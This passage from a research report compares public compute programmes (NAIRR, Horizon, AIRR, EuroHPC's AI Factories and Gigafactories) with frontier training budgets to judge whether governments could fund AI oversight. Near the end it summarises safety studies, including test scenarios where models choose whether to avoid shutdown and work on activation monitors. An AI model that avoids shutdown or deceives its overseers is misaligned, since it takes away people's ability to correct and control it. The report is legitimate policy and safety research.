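- 136 on Expanse AI, in San Diego
- 80 on Bridges-2, in Pittsburgh
- 80 on Anvil AI, at Purdue University

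Adding the older Nvidia chips on the list at their rated speeds brings the total to roughly 1,800 H100-equivalents, excluding several specialized AI accelerators, which are hard to compare with GPUs. This total is less than half of the 3.77 exaFLOPS, and NAIRR has to share these machines.

### Horizon

One new machine, Horizon, has several times the capacity of everything on that list. NSF paid for it, TACC runs it, and it opened to early users in November 2026 with 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, according to *Horizon Opens to Early Users* (Yarbrough, 2026).

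Horizon also shows why a speed in FLOPS means little without the numerical precision. Yarbrough gives its peak as 140 petaFLOPS, or 0.14 exaFLOPS, for the 64-bit arithmetic that scientific simulations use. For AI, the same chips are rated at 20 exaFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic and 80 exaFLOPS in 4-bit. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, which are less exact but often good enough for AI.

The 16-bit figure is probably still too high for comparisons with other machines. It equals 5 × 10^15 operations per second for each chip, about twice Nvidia's rating for ordinary calculations on this type of Blackwell chip. The higher rating assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips the half of multiplications that involve zeros. Most training can't use sparsity, and CSET left it out of the NAIRR estimate. Without it, Horizon has about 10 exaFLOPS, or around 10,000 H100-equivalents.

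Horizon's awards are large by academic standards. In the first round, a team could request 125,000 to 500,000 service units for six months, according to TACC's *LCCF Allocations*. One unit is an hour on a node with two Blackwell GPUs, so the largest award is a million GPU-hours, enough to run 228 GPUs continuously for six months. That award equals about 2.5 million H100-hours and would be worth $5 million at an assumed $2 per H100-hour, more than three times the overseer compute in the illustrative training run discussed earlier.

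Few teams are likely to get that much. TACC expects typical requests to be much smaller than the maximum, and it sharply reduces awards to lower-ranked proposals. A board of academic researchers judges each proposal on its scientific merit, methods and need for a large machine, and NSF gives final approval. Applicants must also show that they already have peer-reviewed research funding for the work, which favors established groups.

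The leader of a Horizon project is usually an academic at an American institution. American companies, especially small ones, may also apply if they make the results public. TACC particularly welcomes joint projects between companies and universities. Each project leader can hold only one Horizon allocation at a time, whether it comes directly from TACC or through NAIRR.

### Getting time through NAIRR

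Applying to NAIRR takes much less work. According to Dahan and colleagues, researchers can apply at any time with a proposal of no more than three pages. At least two reviewers read each proposal in a roughly monthly cycle, and a committee then matches successful projects to machines. Applicants hear back within three months and must use their time within a year. A team that isn't ready for this can request a start-up allocation of up to three months on one machine, and NAIRR reviews those requests within two weeks.

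Award sizes vary because applicants calculate how many GPU-hours they need, and the committee can change the amount. Dahan and colleagues give a small example, a class of 150 students that needs 3,000 GPU-hours for its final projects. Granted describes a larger option, sole use of at least four Nvidia DGX machines for a month or more. With eight GPUs in each machine, the minimum is about 23,000 GPU-hours.

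Research on oversight fits the program's aims well because the program's first focus area includes AI interpretability, security and trust. All users must work through an eligible organization in the United States and make their research products openly available. Dahan and colleagues say only that commercial entities "may be eligible", while Granted says that start-ups and small businesses qualify if they hold federal grants. NSF plans to make it easier for start-ups and small businesses to take part in NAIRR's next phase.

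Every organization that supplies computing, including the companies, has a representative on the matching committee. This could be awkward for anyone studying how a supplier's model deceives its overseers. NAIRR partly addresses this by letting applicants who need only government-funded machines ask to keep their proposals hidden from the outside partners.

### Donated computing

Companies and nonprofits supply an important part of NAIRR's computing. NSF lists $30 million of support from Nvidia, including $24 million in cloud computing, and $20 million in cloud credits from Microsoft. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and AI's effects on society. Anthropic offered ten researchers working on climate change access to its Claude model.

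Some donors promised chip time instead of money. Voltage Park's *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025) confirms that the company, which rents out GPUs, is giving one million H100-hours. That is enough to run 114 chips for a year, and nearly as much as the total time CSET found on the pilot's government-funded machines in 2024.

However, donors can stop providing compute. Dahan and colleagues list Nvidia's, Amazon's and Google's clouds as "on pause" in January 2026, while Microsoft's and Voltage Park's remained available. Nvidia's machines were available again in September, according to Granted. A team that needs the same hardware for several years is probably safer on a government machine.

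Donated credits also tie researchers to the donor's products. Credits for using a company's finished model let a researcher test it as an overseer, but usually not inspect its internals or train it freely. Raw chip time allows both if the model's weights are public.

### NAIRR's budget and the regional hubs

A House committee recommended $25 million for the NAIRR pilot for fiscal year 2026, according to the Council of Graduate Schools' *House Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary* (2025). The House and the Senate still had to agree on a final bill, so NAIRR may have received a different amount or nothing.

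NSF's budget documents give a total for all AI work but no separate amount for NAIRR. According to the AI chapter of NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026), the agency will take NAIRR beyond the pilot stage. The chapter lists total AI funding as $965 million for 2025 and "TBD" for 2026, and the request for 2027 is $655 million, about a third less than in 2025. NSF had earlier requested the same $655 million for 2026 in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*.

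In August 2026, NSF announced another $100 million for State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs, which are partnerships between governments, universities, companies and charities. By Granted's account, NSF expects to make about ten awards of $4 million to $12 million each, spread over five years. The money pays for coordination and training, and the partners must supply the computing themselves. If that is right, the program could give more people access to existing machines, but it will buy few if any chips. Proposals were due on November 4, so the hubs are unlikely to offer computing before 2027.

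Granted argues that a shortage of GPUs was never NAIRR's main problem. It says researchers at smaller universities had no obvious place to apply and nobody to ask when a job failed. The new spending is consistent with that argument, since both the operations center and the hubs pay largely for people and organization. The argument is less convincing for oversight research, because training a large model against several overseers takes far more than the few thousand GPU-hours that suffice for a course, and user support can't substitute for that compute.

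### Energy Department machines and CalCompute

The Energy Department has more powerful computers than NSF. Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory, has 63,744 Intel GPUs, with a combined rated speed equal to that of about 54,000 H100s. It was built for science, and much of its time goes to simulations. The department awards a large share of the time on its biggest machines through an annual competition called INCITE, which is open to companies as well as universities.

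Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* describes a partnership with Nvidia and Oracle to build two AI supercomputers at the site, including the department's largest. The partners said in October 2025 that the larger machine, Solstice, would have 100,000 Blackwell chips and the smaller, Equinox, 10,000. At the rated speeds used for Horizon, Solstice would equal about 250,000 H100s. The laboratory describes both machines as a resource for the department's own researchers.

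The department also leads the Genesis Mission, a federal program to speed up science with AI. *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the White House put federal commitments to the program at more than $5 billion and the department announced the first 278 projects. The sum isn't a compute budget, and the program's goals include better power grids, earlier detection of biological threats and faster design of weapons. Its consortium has more than 340 members, including 157 companies, but membership doesn't necessarily bring free computing. Microsoft, for instance, a member, is giving researchers $40 million in cloud and AI credits over three years.

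California's CalCompute is at a much earlier stage and can't yet be counted as capacity. SB 53, a 2025 state law, called for a consortium to design a public computing cluster and report to the legislature by January 1, 2027. Under the law, this work depends on state funding.

### The British AI Research Resource

Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) started with two machines. Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, cost £225 million and has 5,448 H100-generation Nvidia chips. Dawn, at the University of Cambridge, has 1,024 Intel GPUs of the type used in Aurora. Their combined rated speed equals that of about 6,300 H100s.

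Isambard-AI has about 5.4 exaFLOPS in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, roughly half as much as Horizon. Its advertised speed of 21 exaFLOPS, which makes it look slightly faster than Horizon, is for 8-bit arithmetic with sparsity.

The UK government has pledged to expand AIRR twentyfold by 2030 and has committed £750 million to another large supercomputer. Twenty times Isambard-AI alone would be about 109,000 H100-equivalents. These plans matter more for oversight than the present machines do, because 6,300 H100-equivalents split among many projects leave little room for large training experiments.

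Researchers at universities and public bodies can apply for time, as can small and medium-sized companies. The simplest route, Gateway, offers up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months, worth about $20,000 at $2 an hour. That would be plenty for a small project like SkyRL-SQL, but probably not for one with as many training set-ups as the DeepMind debate experiment. Larger awards come through competitions, some on themes the government chooses.

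The UK government can also give safety researchers priority access. When it announced Isambard-AI in 2023, it promised this to the state body now called the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and studies how to control them. The institute can therefore work on oversight without competing with climate scientists and drug designers for every GPU-hour.

### The European AI Factories

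The European Union buys supercomputers jointly with its member states through an organization called EuroHPC. It has set up AI Factories around these machines, and these combine computing time with training, data and technical help. By late 2025, EuroHPC had selected 19 AI Factories.

EuroHPC's largest machine is JUPITER, at Jülich in Germany, with about 24,000 H100-equivalents. It cost around €500 million, including several years of operation, and EuroHPC paid half. Three older machines add roughly 4,500 H100-equivalents each: LUMI in Finland, Leonardo in Italy and MareNostrum 5 in Spain. EuroHPC shares the time on each machine with the countries that helped pay for it, and about half of JUPITER's time belongs to Germany.

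EuroHPC has separate routes for companies and researchers. The free routes for companies are aimed at start-ups and small and medium-sized firms:

- Playground gives newcomers 5,000 GPU-hours.
- Fast Lane gives up to 50,000 GPU-hours to companies that already know how to use a supercomputer.
- Large Scale is for projects that need more than 50,000 GPU-hours, and the review is more thorough.

Researchers at universities and public institutes apply through calls for AI in science, and independent experts compare their proposals. Companies have faster routes because start-ups often can't wait months for a decision. These routes could suit a small firm that builds overseer models, which could test an idea on Playground and then move to a larger award in the same system.

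### The Gigafactories

The AI Gigafactories would be far larger. In July 2026, EuroHPC opened a tender for seven sites in two lots. Each site in the smaller lot would start with 25,000 chips and grow to 75,000, while each site in the larger lot would start with 40,000 and grow to 100,000. Depending on how the sites are divided between the lots, the seven would open with a total of 175,000 to 280,000 chips and grow to between 525,000 and 700,000. An opening total of 175,000 would be more than seven times as many chips as JUPITER has.

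Private investors are supposed to pay for most of this. The Union can pay at most 17 percent of the capital cost of the computing equipment, and member states have to pay at least as much as the Union. If a site spent €3 billion on computing equipment, the Union could pay up to €510 million. If it paid the full amount, member states would have to pay at least €510 million too, leaving up to €1.98 billion for private investors.

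The public side gets computing time in return, through off-take contracts that run over five years. These contracts help the builder borrow money, because part of its income is certain. Governments can pass the chip time on to others, but they don't control the whole site. The operator still has to sell the remaining capacity, probably to whoever pays most.

Bids closed in November 2026. The chip numbers are tender requirements, so no one can use that compute yet. Sites of this size need land, power and a steady supply of advanced chips. Governments that want to reserve computing time for oversight have the most influence now, before they sign the off-take contracts.

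### What a frontier developer could use

Frontier developers take part in NAIRR mainly as donors. If Granted's description of the rules is right, a large company without federal grants can't get time there. Horizon is more open, since TACC sets no upper limit on the size of American companies that apply. A frontier developer could join a university in a study of debate or AI critique and receive up to a million GPU-hours. But it would have to publish the results, so it couldn't use Horizon to supervise the training of a secret commercial model.

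The Energy Department's large computers work similarly. A company can compete for free computing time if it publishes its results. If it wants to keep them private, it can pay the full cost of access, so it gets no subsidy.

AIRR and the AI Factories' free access routes for companies are meant for small firms. Under the EU's definition, a small or medium-sized company must have fewer than 250 employees, which excludes the big developers. They could still contribute to a university's project, for example by advising on its experiments or supplying a model.

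Of these programs, only the Gigafactories could plausibly support oversight inside a frontier training run, because they would be large enough and would sell time commercially. A developer could rent chips there like any other customer, and a government could offer some of the hours from an off-take contract if the developer uses them for oversight.

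## How large is public compute beside a frontier training budget?

Public compute is tiny compared with a frontier developer's budget, but some programs are large enough to supply the compute for modest oversight of a single frontier run. If checking added 5 percent to the cost of a $1 billion run, JUPITER could supply the extra compute with about an eighth of its yearly capacity. If checking doubled the cost, no machine now in service could supply the extra compute within a year. For a mid-sized model, every program could supply enough even if checking doubled the cost, at least on paper.

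### What frontier developers spend

People use "training budget" for three very different amounts. The smallest is the cost of the final training run that produces a released model. The next is a developer's yearly spending on research compute, which also covers experiments, synthetic data and models it never releases. The largest is capital spending on chips and data centers, which developers usually use for several years, both to train models and to serve customers.

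The largest known final training run produced Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At the 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour used earlier, that is about 350 million H100 GPU-hours, or $700 million at $2 an hour.

That price depends heavily on how well the software uses the chips. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that pretraining achieves 15 to 35 percent of a chip's rated speed and that a GPU-hour costs $1.50 to $3.00. Under those assumptions, a run of Grok 4's size would cost $600 million to $2.8 billion. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, charts Epoch AI's cost estimates up to July 2026 and puts the most expensive run in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The chart spreads the price of the hardware over its useful life instead of using rental prices, which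 partly explains the lower figure. A billion dollars is a reasonable round number for a run of this size.

Developers have probably done larger runs since. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which would put the largest runs of late 2026 at roughly 4 × 10^27 FLOP. But individual models don't always follow the trend. OpenAI used less compute for the final run of GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, although Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop, counting experiments. OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

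Total compute bills are higher because they include serving customers. OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Anthropic's stock-market listing documents show that it spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports a bill of $9.9 billion for the third quarter alone. If at least half of that still went to research, Anthropic was spending about $20 billion a year or more on research compute.

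Long-term commitments are larger still. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, mostly on infrastructure, including about $448 billion before the end of 2030. The figure comes from an amended filing. A week earlier, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reported a lower figure from the original filing.

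Much of this money will pay for data centers that other companies build. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt AI data center at $38 billion, plus $0.9 billion a year to operate. OpenAI was using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so at that price its computing capacity would have cost about $72 billion to build. Epoch AI projected in June that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026.

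The UK government plans to invest up to £2 billion in public compute by 2030. At an assumed $1.30 to the pound, that is about 7 percent of the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data center, so the UK can have little influence on the total supply of chips. To judge whether it could subsidize oversight, it is better to compare the investment with the cost of a training run and the research behind it, because nobody is proposing that a government pay for a developer's data centers.

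### What public machines could train

At the speed and 40 percent use assumed earlier, an H100 performs about 1.26 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. The table applies this rate to whole machines and assumes that a single user has each one all year, which no public operator would allow.

| Machine | FLOP in a year | Time for a run of 10^26 FLOP | Time for a run of Grok 4's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR, government-funded machines | 2 × 10^25 | 4.4 years | 22 years |
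| Isambard-AI | 7 × 10^25 | 17 months | 7 years |
| Horizon | 1.3 × 10^26 | 10 months | 4 years |
| JUPITER | 3 × 10^26 | 4 months | 20 months |
| Aurora | 7 × 10^26 | 8 weeks | 9 months |
| Everything OpenAI used at the end of 2025 | 2 × 10^28 | 2 days | 8 days |

The last row uses Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. OpenAI needs many of those chips to serve customers, so in practice it couldn't train Grok 4 in eight days. NAIRR's government-funded machines, Horizon, Aurora, Britain's AIRR and JUPITER together have about 96,000 H100-equivalents, only 5.5 percent of OpenAI's total.

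The table's assumption of 40 percent utilization is also optimistic for some of this work. At 25 percent, the middle of Denain and Wu's range for pretraining, every time in the table would be 60 percent longer. They assume much lower utilization for reinforcement learning, because the model spends much of its time generating text, which uses chips less efficiently than training does. Overseer models also mostly read and generate text, so a FLOP count would understate the chip time they need. GPU-hours are a better measure of oversight, because the operator has to provide the chip for the whole hour however efficiently the software uses it.

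These figures show that a government can't use its present machines to train a rival to the leading models with close supervision from start to finish. JUPITER would have needed 20 months with no other users to match Grok 4's training compute, and the frontier would have advanced by then.

### What public money buys

The EU plans to buy computing time at its Gigafactories instead of owning them, so its contribution is easier to measure in money. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) covers seven sites, four medium and three large. In the first phase, the Union would pay €100 million for each medium site and €200 million for each large one, a total of €1 billion. Matching money from participating states would bring the public total to about €2 billion, or €400 million a year if the payments run for five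 years.

At an assumed €2 per GPU-hour, €400 million buys 200 million GPU-hours, enough to run about 23,000 chips continuously for a year. That is almost as many chips as JUPITER has, and about a tenth of the 220,000 H100-equivalents that the seven sites must have when they open.

Two euros an hour is a plausible price for chip time alone under a long contract. Epoch AI reports that one-year rentals of H100s fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to a little over $2 during 2024. But recent buyers have had to pay extra for flexibility. Anthropic bought about half of its third-quarter compute under short-term commitments, which it said cost "significantly more" than comparable multi-year deals. A government that wanted oversight compute at short notice would pay the same premium.

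EuroHPC also wants a managed service rather than plain chip time, with software and support at the level the site offers its commercial customers. That may well cost more than €2 an hour. The same money would pay for about 15,000 chips at €3 an hour, or about 30,000 at €1.50.

The purchase looks much smaller when it is spread over seven sites, with about 2,300 chips at each medium site and 4,600 at each large one. Several governments will have a claim on the computing time, and they'll want it for their own researchers, companies and public services.

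Frontier developers now spend far more than this. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, close to what the EU and its member states plan to spend each year at the Gigafactories. Anthropic now spends at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year. Even its existing safety work probably uses more compute than the EU purchase would provide. If safety work still takes 6 percent of research compute, the share EconoTimes reported for one week in July, it uses about $1.2 billion of the $20 billion a year estimated above.

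### The bill for overseeing a $1 billion run

A subsidy for oversight only has to pay for the added checking, not the whole training run. Suppose the run costs $1 billion and oversight adds 5, 30 or 100 percent. Five percent might cover a cheap AI judge that reads a sample of the model's work. Thirty percent is near the lower end of the measured overheads for AI judges on small models, and 100 percent is possible for debate or for a large judge that reads everything.

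At $2 per H100-hour, the three bills come to 25 million, 150 million and 500 million hours. The table shows how much of each program's yearly capacity those hours would take.

| Program | H100-hours a year | 5% overhead ($50 million) | 30% overhead ($300 million) | 100% overhead ($1 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR, government-funded machines | 16 million | 160% | 950% | 3,200% |
| AIRR | 55 million | 45% | 270% | 910% |
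| Horizon | 88 million | 29% | 170% | 570% |
| EU purchase at the Gigafactories, first phase | 200 million | 13% | 75% | 250% |
| JUPITER | 210 million | 12% | 71% | 240% |
| Aurora | 473 million | 5% | 32% | 106% |

Every program except NAIRR has enough capacity for the 5 percent overhead. Only Aurora, JUPITER and the EU purchase could cover a 30 percent overhead, and two of those would have to give up most of a year's capacity. No program could cover a 100 percent overhead, though Aurora comes close.

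The figures assume that the whole overhead is compute. If half of it went on expert graders, each share in the table would halve.

Even the smallest overhead would displace a lot of other work. It would take 25 million hours on JUPITER, as much as 500 of the EU's largest Fast Lane awards. A government would have to justify giving that time to one large company instead of 500 small ones, which would be difficult because the $50 million involved is less than half a day of Anthropic's compute spending.

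The table also leaves out trial experiments. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 12.3 percent of research compute spending at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, compared with about a tenth at OpenAI. If work on oversight follows the same pattern, a method that adds $50 million to the final run would cost about $220 million to $520 million in total. The high end would buy more compute than JUPITER could supply in a year.

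However, developers don't repeat all those trials for every run, and other developers can use the results if someone publishes them. A government that paid for the trials might therefore get more for its money than one that paid for the checking in a single run. Trials can also wait, so they suit public machines better.

### Queues and peaks

Yearly totals don't show whether a system has enough chips available at once. An overseer model has to score attempts while the other model trains, so it needs its chips during the run, not whenever the operator has some free. Using 25 million H100-hours over a 90-day run takes about 11,600 chips working at once. AIRR and Horizon have fewer than that, although they could apparently supply that many hours over a year. JUPITER would have to set aside nearly half its capacity for three months. A 30 percent overhead would need about 69,000 H100-equivalents,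 more than Aurora has.

Interruptions could also cost the developer more than the $50 million subsidy is worth. A $1 billion run over 90 days uses about $11 million of compute a day, so if training had to stop whenever the public machine was unavailable, five days of waiting would cost about $55 million. A developer could keep its own overseer chips in reserve, but with enough of them to keep training going, it would have little need for the public ones.

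The Gigafactories could handle the peak more easily. A large site with 40,000 chips could set aside 11,600 of them for three months. Those chip-hours would use about 63 percent of what the Union and participating states plan to buy there in a year, but they would exceed the planned annual purchase at a medium site.

The site might not free that many chips. Under EuroHPC's tender, operators will schedule public work alongside commercial customers' work. For exceptionally heavy jobs, they must try to provide an undivided block of computing, but only "on a best-efforts basis" and by mutual agreement. A training run that costs $11 million a day needs a firmer commitment. Governments could ask for one in the specific contracts that follow, probably at a higher price.

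Much oversight work doesn't need such a promise. Researchers can train an overseer model in advance, search for weaknesses in a grader or rerun a failed experiment next week. A developer can also check a finished model's past attempts for signs of cheating. This work can run on whatever chips are free, so a public machine with a queue is good enough.

### The bill for a mid-sized model

The comparison reverses for mid-sized developers, which spend much less. Z.ai spent $216 million on research compute in the year Denain and Wu studied, from mid-2024 to mid-2025. Final runs took 12.3 percent of that, or about $27 million. MiniMax's final runs cost about $32 million over a slightly later year. These sums cover all the models each company released in its period, so $27 million is a high estimate for a single run by a developer of this size.

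For such a run, overheads of 5, 30 and 100 percent come to $1.35 million, $8.1 million and $27 million, or about 0.7 million, 4 million and 13.5 million H100-hours. Covering the 100 percent overhead would take 86 percent of the annual capacity of NAIRR's government-funded machines, 24 percent of AIRR's and about 6 percent of JUPITER's. Covering the 30 percent overhead would take 26, 7 and 2 percent.

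Over 90 days, a 5 percent overhead would need about 300 chips at once, and a 30 percent overhead about 1,900. Either would fit on Isambard-AI or Horizon. A 100 percent overhead, which doubles the compute, would need about 6,250 chips, nearly all of AIRR.

The obstacle is the size of individual awards. The largest award on Horizon, equal to about 2.5 million H100-hours, would cover the 5 percent overhead several times over and about 60 percent of the 30 percent overhead. No other standard route offers nearly as much. Fast Lane's 50,000 GPU-hours would cover only about 7 percent of the 5 percent overhead, and AIRR's Gateway route would cover less than 2 percent of it. A British or European company would therefore have to win one of the large competitive awards. Program managers could fix this by creating a larger award for oversight, which would not require buying more chips.

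Public compute can therefore support closely supervised training of models somewhat behind the frontier. How useful this is depends on how much researchers can learn from models of that size. The models that Z.ai and MiniMax trained in 2025 were much closer to the frontier than those in the small-model experiments on AI judges, so closely supervised training at their scale would at least test whether the measured overheads and benefits hold for larger models.

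### Will the gap close?

If the price of a GPU-hour halves, €400 million buys twice as many, but frontier developers benefit from the same fall and use it to train larger models. Lower prices help most when the job stays the same size, such as training a mid-sized model or repeating a published experiment.

How a government pays also affects how much computing it gets. The EU plans to agree its price in advance and pay it over several years, which protects it if prices rise but might not get it any more hours if they fall. A government that owns its machine gains nothing from cheaper chips until it replaces the old ones. By Epoch AI's figures, a newer GB200 chip does the work of 2.53 H100s with about 1.4 times the power of one. A site that can't get more electricity could therefore get about 75 percent more computing from the same supply by replacing H100s with GB200s.

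Governments also plan to expand public compute. The EU and its member states could add up to €8 billion in the second phase of the Gigafactories. At €2 per chip-hour, that would pay for about 91,000 more chips over five years, four times as many as in the first phase. They have not committed to spending the full amount, and the EU's half depends on its next long-term budget.

The UK plans to expand AIRR twentyfold between 2025 and 2030, which means growing about 1.8 times a year on average. But the two existing machines didn't grow between July 2025 and April 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament.

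Frontier developers' compute is growing faster than that. Epoch AI estimates that compute spending is rising about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, while the compute used in frontier training runs is growing fivefold. If oversight stays at 5 percent of a run, the compute it needs grows just as fast. At fivefold growth, the oversight that takes 12 percent of JUPITER in the table would take 60 percent after one year and three JUPITERs after two.

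Growth may be slower. In Poleg's chart, the cost of the most expensive run has risen about tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, which is closer to doubling each year. At that rate, the same overhead would take about half of JUPITER after two years. The chart includes only models whose cost can be estimated, so it may miss the biggest recent runs. Even at this slower rate, a public machine of fixed size can cover a given percentage of a frontier run for only a few years.

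Chip scarcity is less of an obstacle than these growth rates suggest. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs of Google and Meta together probably used less than half. A government willing to spend more could outbid some other users, although the leading developers' share is growing.

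Public compute has better prospects below the very top of the frontier, where there will soon be many more models. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030, or close to 60 new ones a year. For a run of exactly 10^26 FLOP, a 5 percent oversight overhead is about 3.5 million H100-hours. The first-phase Gigafactory purchase could cover that overhead for about 57 runs a year, nearly all the new models expected above the threshold. Governments would have to use the whole purchase for oversight, and even then it would cover fewer runs, because many will be much larger than 10^26 FLOP.

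## What has public compute already paid for in oversight research and model training?

Public compute has supported some useful safety research on small and medium-sized models, but very little testing of scalable oversight itself. The clearest examples come from Britain, where safety researchers have a dedicated access route to a national supercomputer. Governments have also helped train general-purpose models, but there is no sign that those models had closer supervision than commercial ones.

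### The AI Security Institute's share of Isambard-AI

Safety was one of the original purposes of Isambard-AI, the largest machine in Britain's AIRR. The University of Bristol's *Isambard AI Project Description* gives the terms of the government grant, which runs from 2023 to 2029. The grant is meant to support research on reducing the risks of frontier AI, "particularly AI safety", as well as general academic work. The terms also list the public bodies the machine should serve, including the taskforce that later became the AI Security Institute.

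The British research council STFC (2024) lists the institute separately from the government's ordinary schemes for allocating time on Isambard. Neither document gives the institute's share in GPU-hours.

The institute also shares some of its compute time with outside researchers. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), Geodesic Research, a small nonprofit in Cambridge, thanks the institute for access to Isambard and says the work would not have been possible without it.

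This route matters because the other large awards on Isambard are mostly for other subjects. UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* offers each project between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours and prioritizes scientific uses of AI such as materials science, nuclear fusion and medical research. The UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity call for researchers* covers fundamental AI research, biosciences, materials, and defense and national security. A study of oversight could perhaps qualify as fundamental AI research, but it would compete with projects that fit the call better.

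### The Alignment Project

In July 2025, the AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. The UK government announced grants of up to £1 million each, plus up to £5 million in cloud credits from Amazon Web Services.

The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications for alignment research funding from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. By then the fund had grown from £15 million to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The £27 million averages £450,000 per funded project.

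At $1.30 to the pound, the Alignment Project's total is almost three times what Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the field, gave to technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy gave about $12 million.

However, the project provides little evidence of how well public machines serve oversight research, because companies supply most of its compute. The government organizes the project, offers expert advice and provides part of the cash. The AWS credits would buy about 3.3 million H100-hours at $2 an hour, or half as many at $4, which is closer to what large cloud providers often charge.

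Only some of the 60 projects concern the supervision of training. One grant went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, for a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Another went to economists at Yale and MIT who study rules and incentives for AI systems. A third supports physicists at Stanford who want to make the outcome of training more predictable. The institute made these awards in February 2026, so it is too early to expect many results. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (September 2026) is one of the first papers to credit an Alignment Project grant.

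The fund's future is also uncertain, which makes it hard for a research group to plan a three-year series of training experiments around it. In February the UK AI Security Institute said a second round would open in the summer. Its *The Alignment Project* page now says that applications are closed and that a similar program is unlikely in 2026, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

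### American and European priorities

The opening call of the NAIRR pilot in the United States, in January 2024, favored projects on "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", which included testing AI systems, making them easier to interpret and defending them against attacks. NSF and the Energy Department announced the first 35 projects that May. Later calls added subjects such as health care and the environment.

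The priority survived the change of administration in a weaker form. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the pilot in January 2025, but the White House's AI Action Plan endorsed NAIRR six months later. The OECD's May 2026 entry, *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR)*, lists four goals: to "advance AI interpretability, security and trust", speed up discovery, expand the AI workforce and widen the use of AI resources. The word "safe" no longer appears, but interpretability research is still useful for oversight.

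The OECD entry doesn't break NAIRR's projects down by subject, so it doesn't show how many pursue a stated goal. When NSF invited bids to run NAIRR's operations center, its examples of breakthroughs came from agriculture, drug discovery, cybersecurity and education.

In the EU, none of the EuroHPC access routes described earlier is reserved for safety research. A team that wants to study oversight can apply, but its proposal has to compete as science or as a business idea.

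### Four papers that credit Isambard

Five searches of the preprint server arXiv found four safety papers that credit Isambard-AI. None tests debate or uses a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one.

This is weak evidence about what researchers have done. A search like this could easily miss a debate experiment run on a public machine, because researchers don't always name the machine they used, some projects take more than a year to publish, and the AI Security Institute may keep some of its work private. But if public compute were already supporting many oversight experiments, the search would probably have found at least one or two.

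Geodesic's paper on "inoculation" is one of the four. Another, *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026), examines tools that monitor a model's internal signals while it runs. Its funders also include Toyota Motor Europe, the American charity Coefficient Giving and the US Office of Naval Research, so it is hard to say how much the work depended on the British chips.

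The remaining two papers explain their methods in enough detail to show what the compute bought.

### Training on stories about well-behaved AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on text full of misbehaving AIs makes a model behave worse. Working with Geodesic, they trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. One model got ordinary web text, and a second got text with most discussion of AI removed. Two others got added synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AIs behaved either badly or well in high-stakes situations.

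Each model then faced thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, such as accepting a shutdown or avoiding it. Before post-training, the model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 45 percent of the time. Removing discussion of AI reduced this to 31 percent, and adding good examples reduced it to 9 percent. Adding bad examples raised it to 51 percent.

Tice and colleagues had written the synthetic documents to match these scenarios, so the model might have learned the answers. They checked this with a second set of questions for which they had written no documents, and the rate still fell from 40 to 6 percent. The difference also remained after post-training. When the researchers told the finished models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model chose badly 34 percent of the time and the one trained with good examples 9 percent.

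The method slightly lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability, by 2 to 4 percentage points. It also failed to prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to misbehave more broadly.

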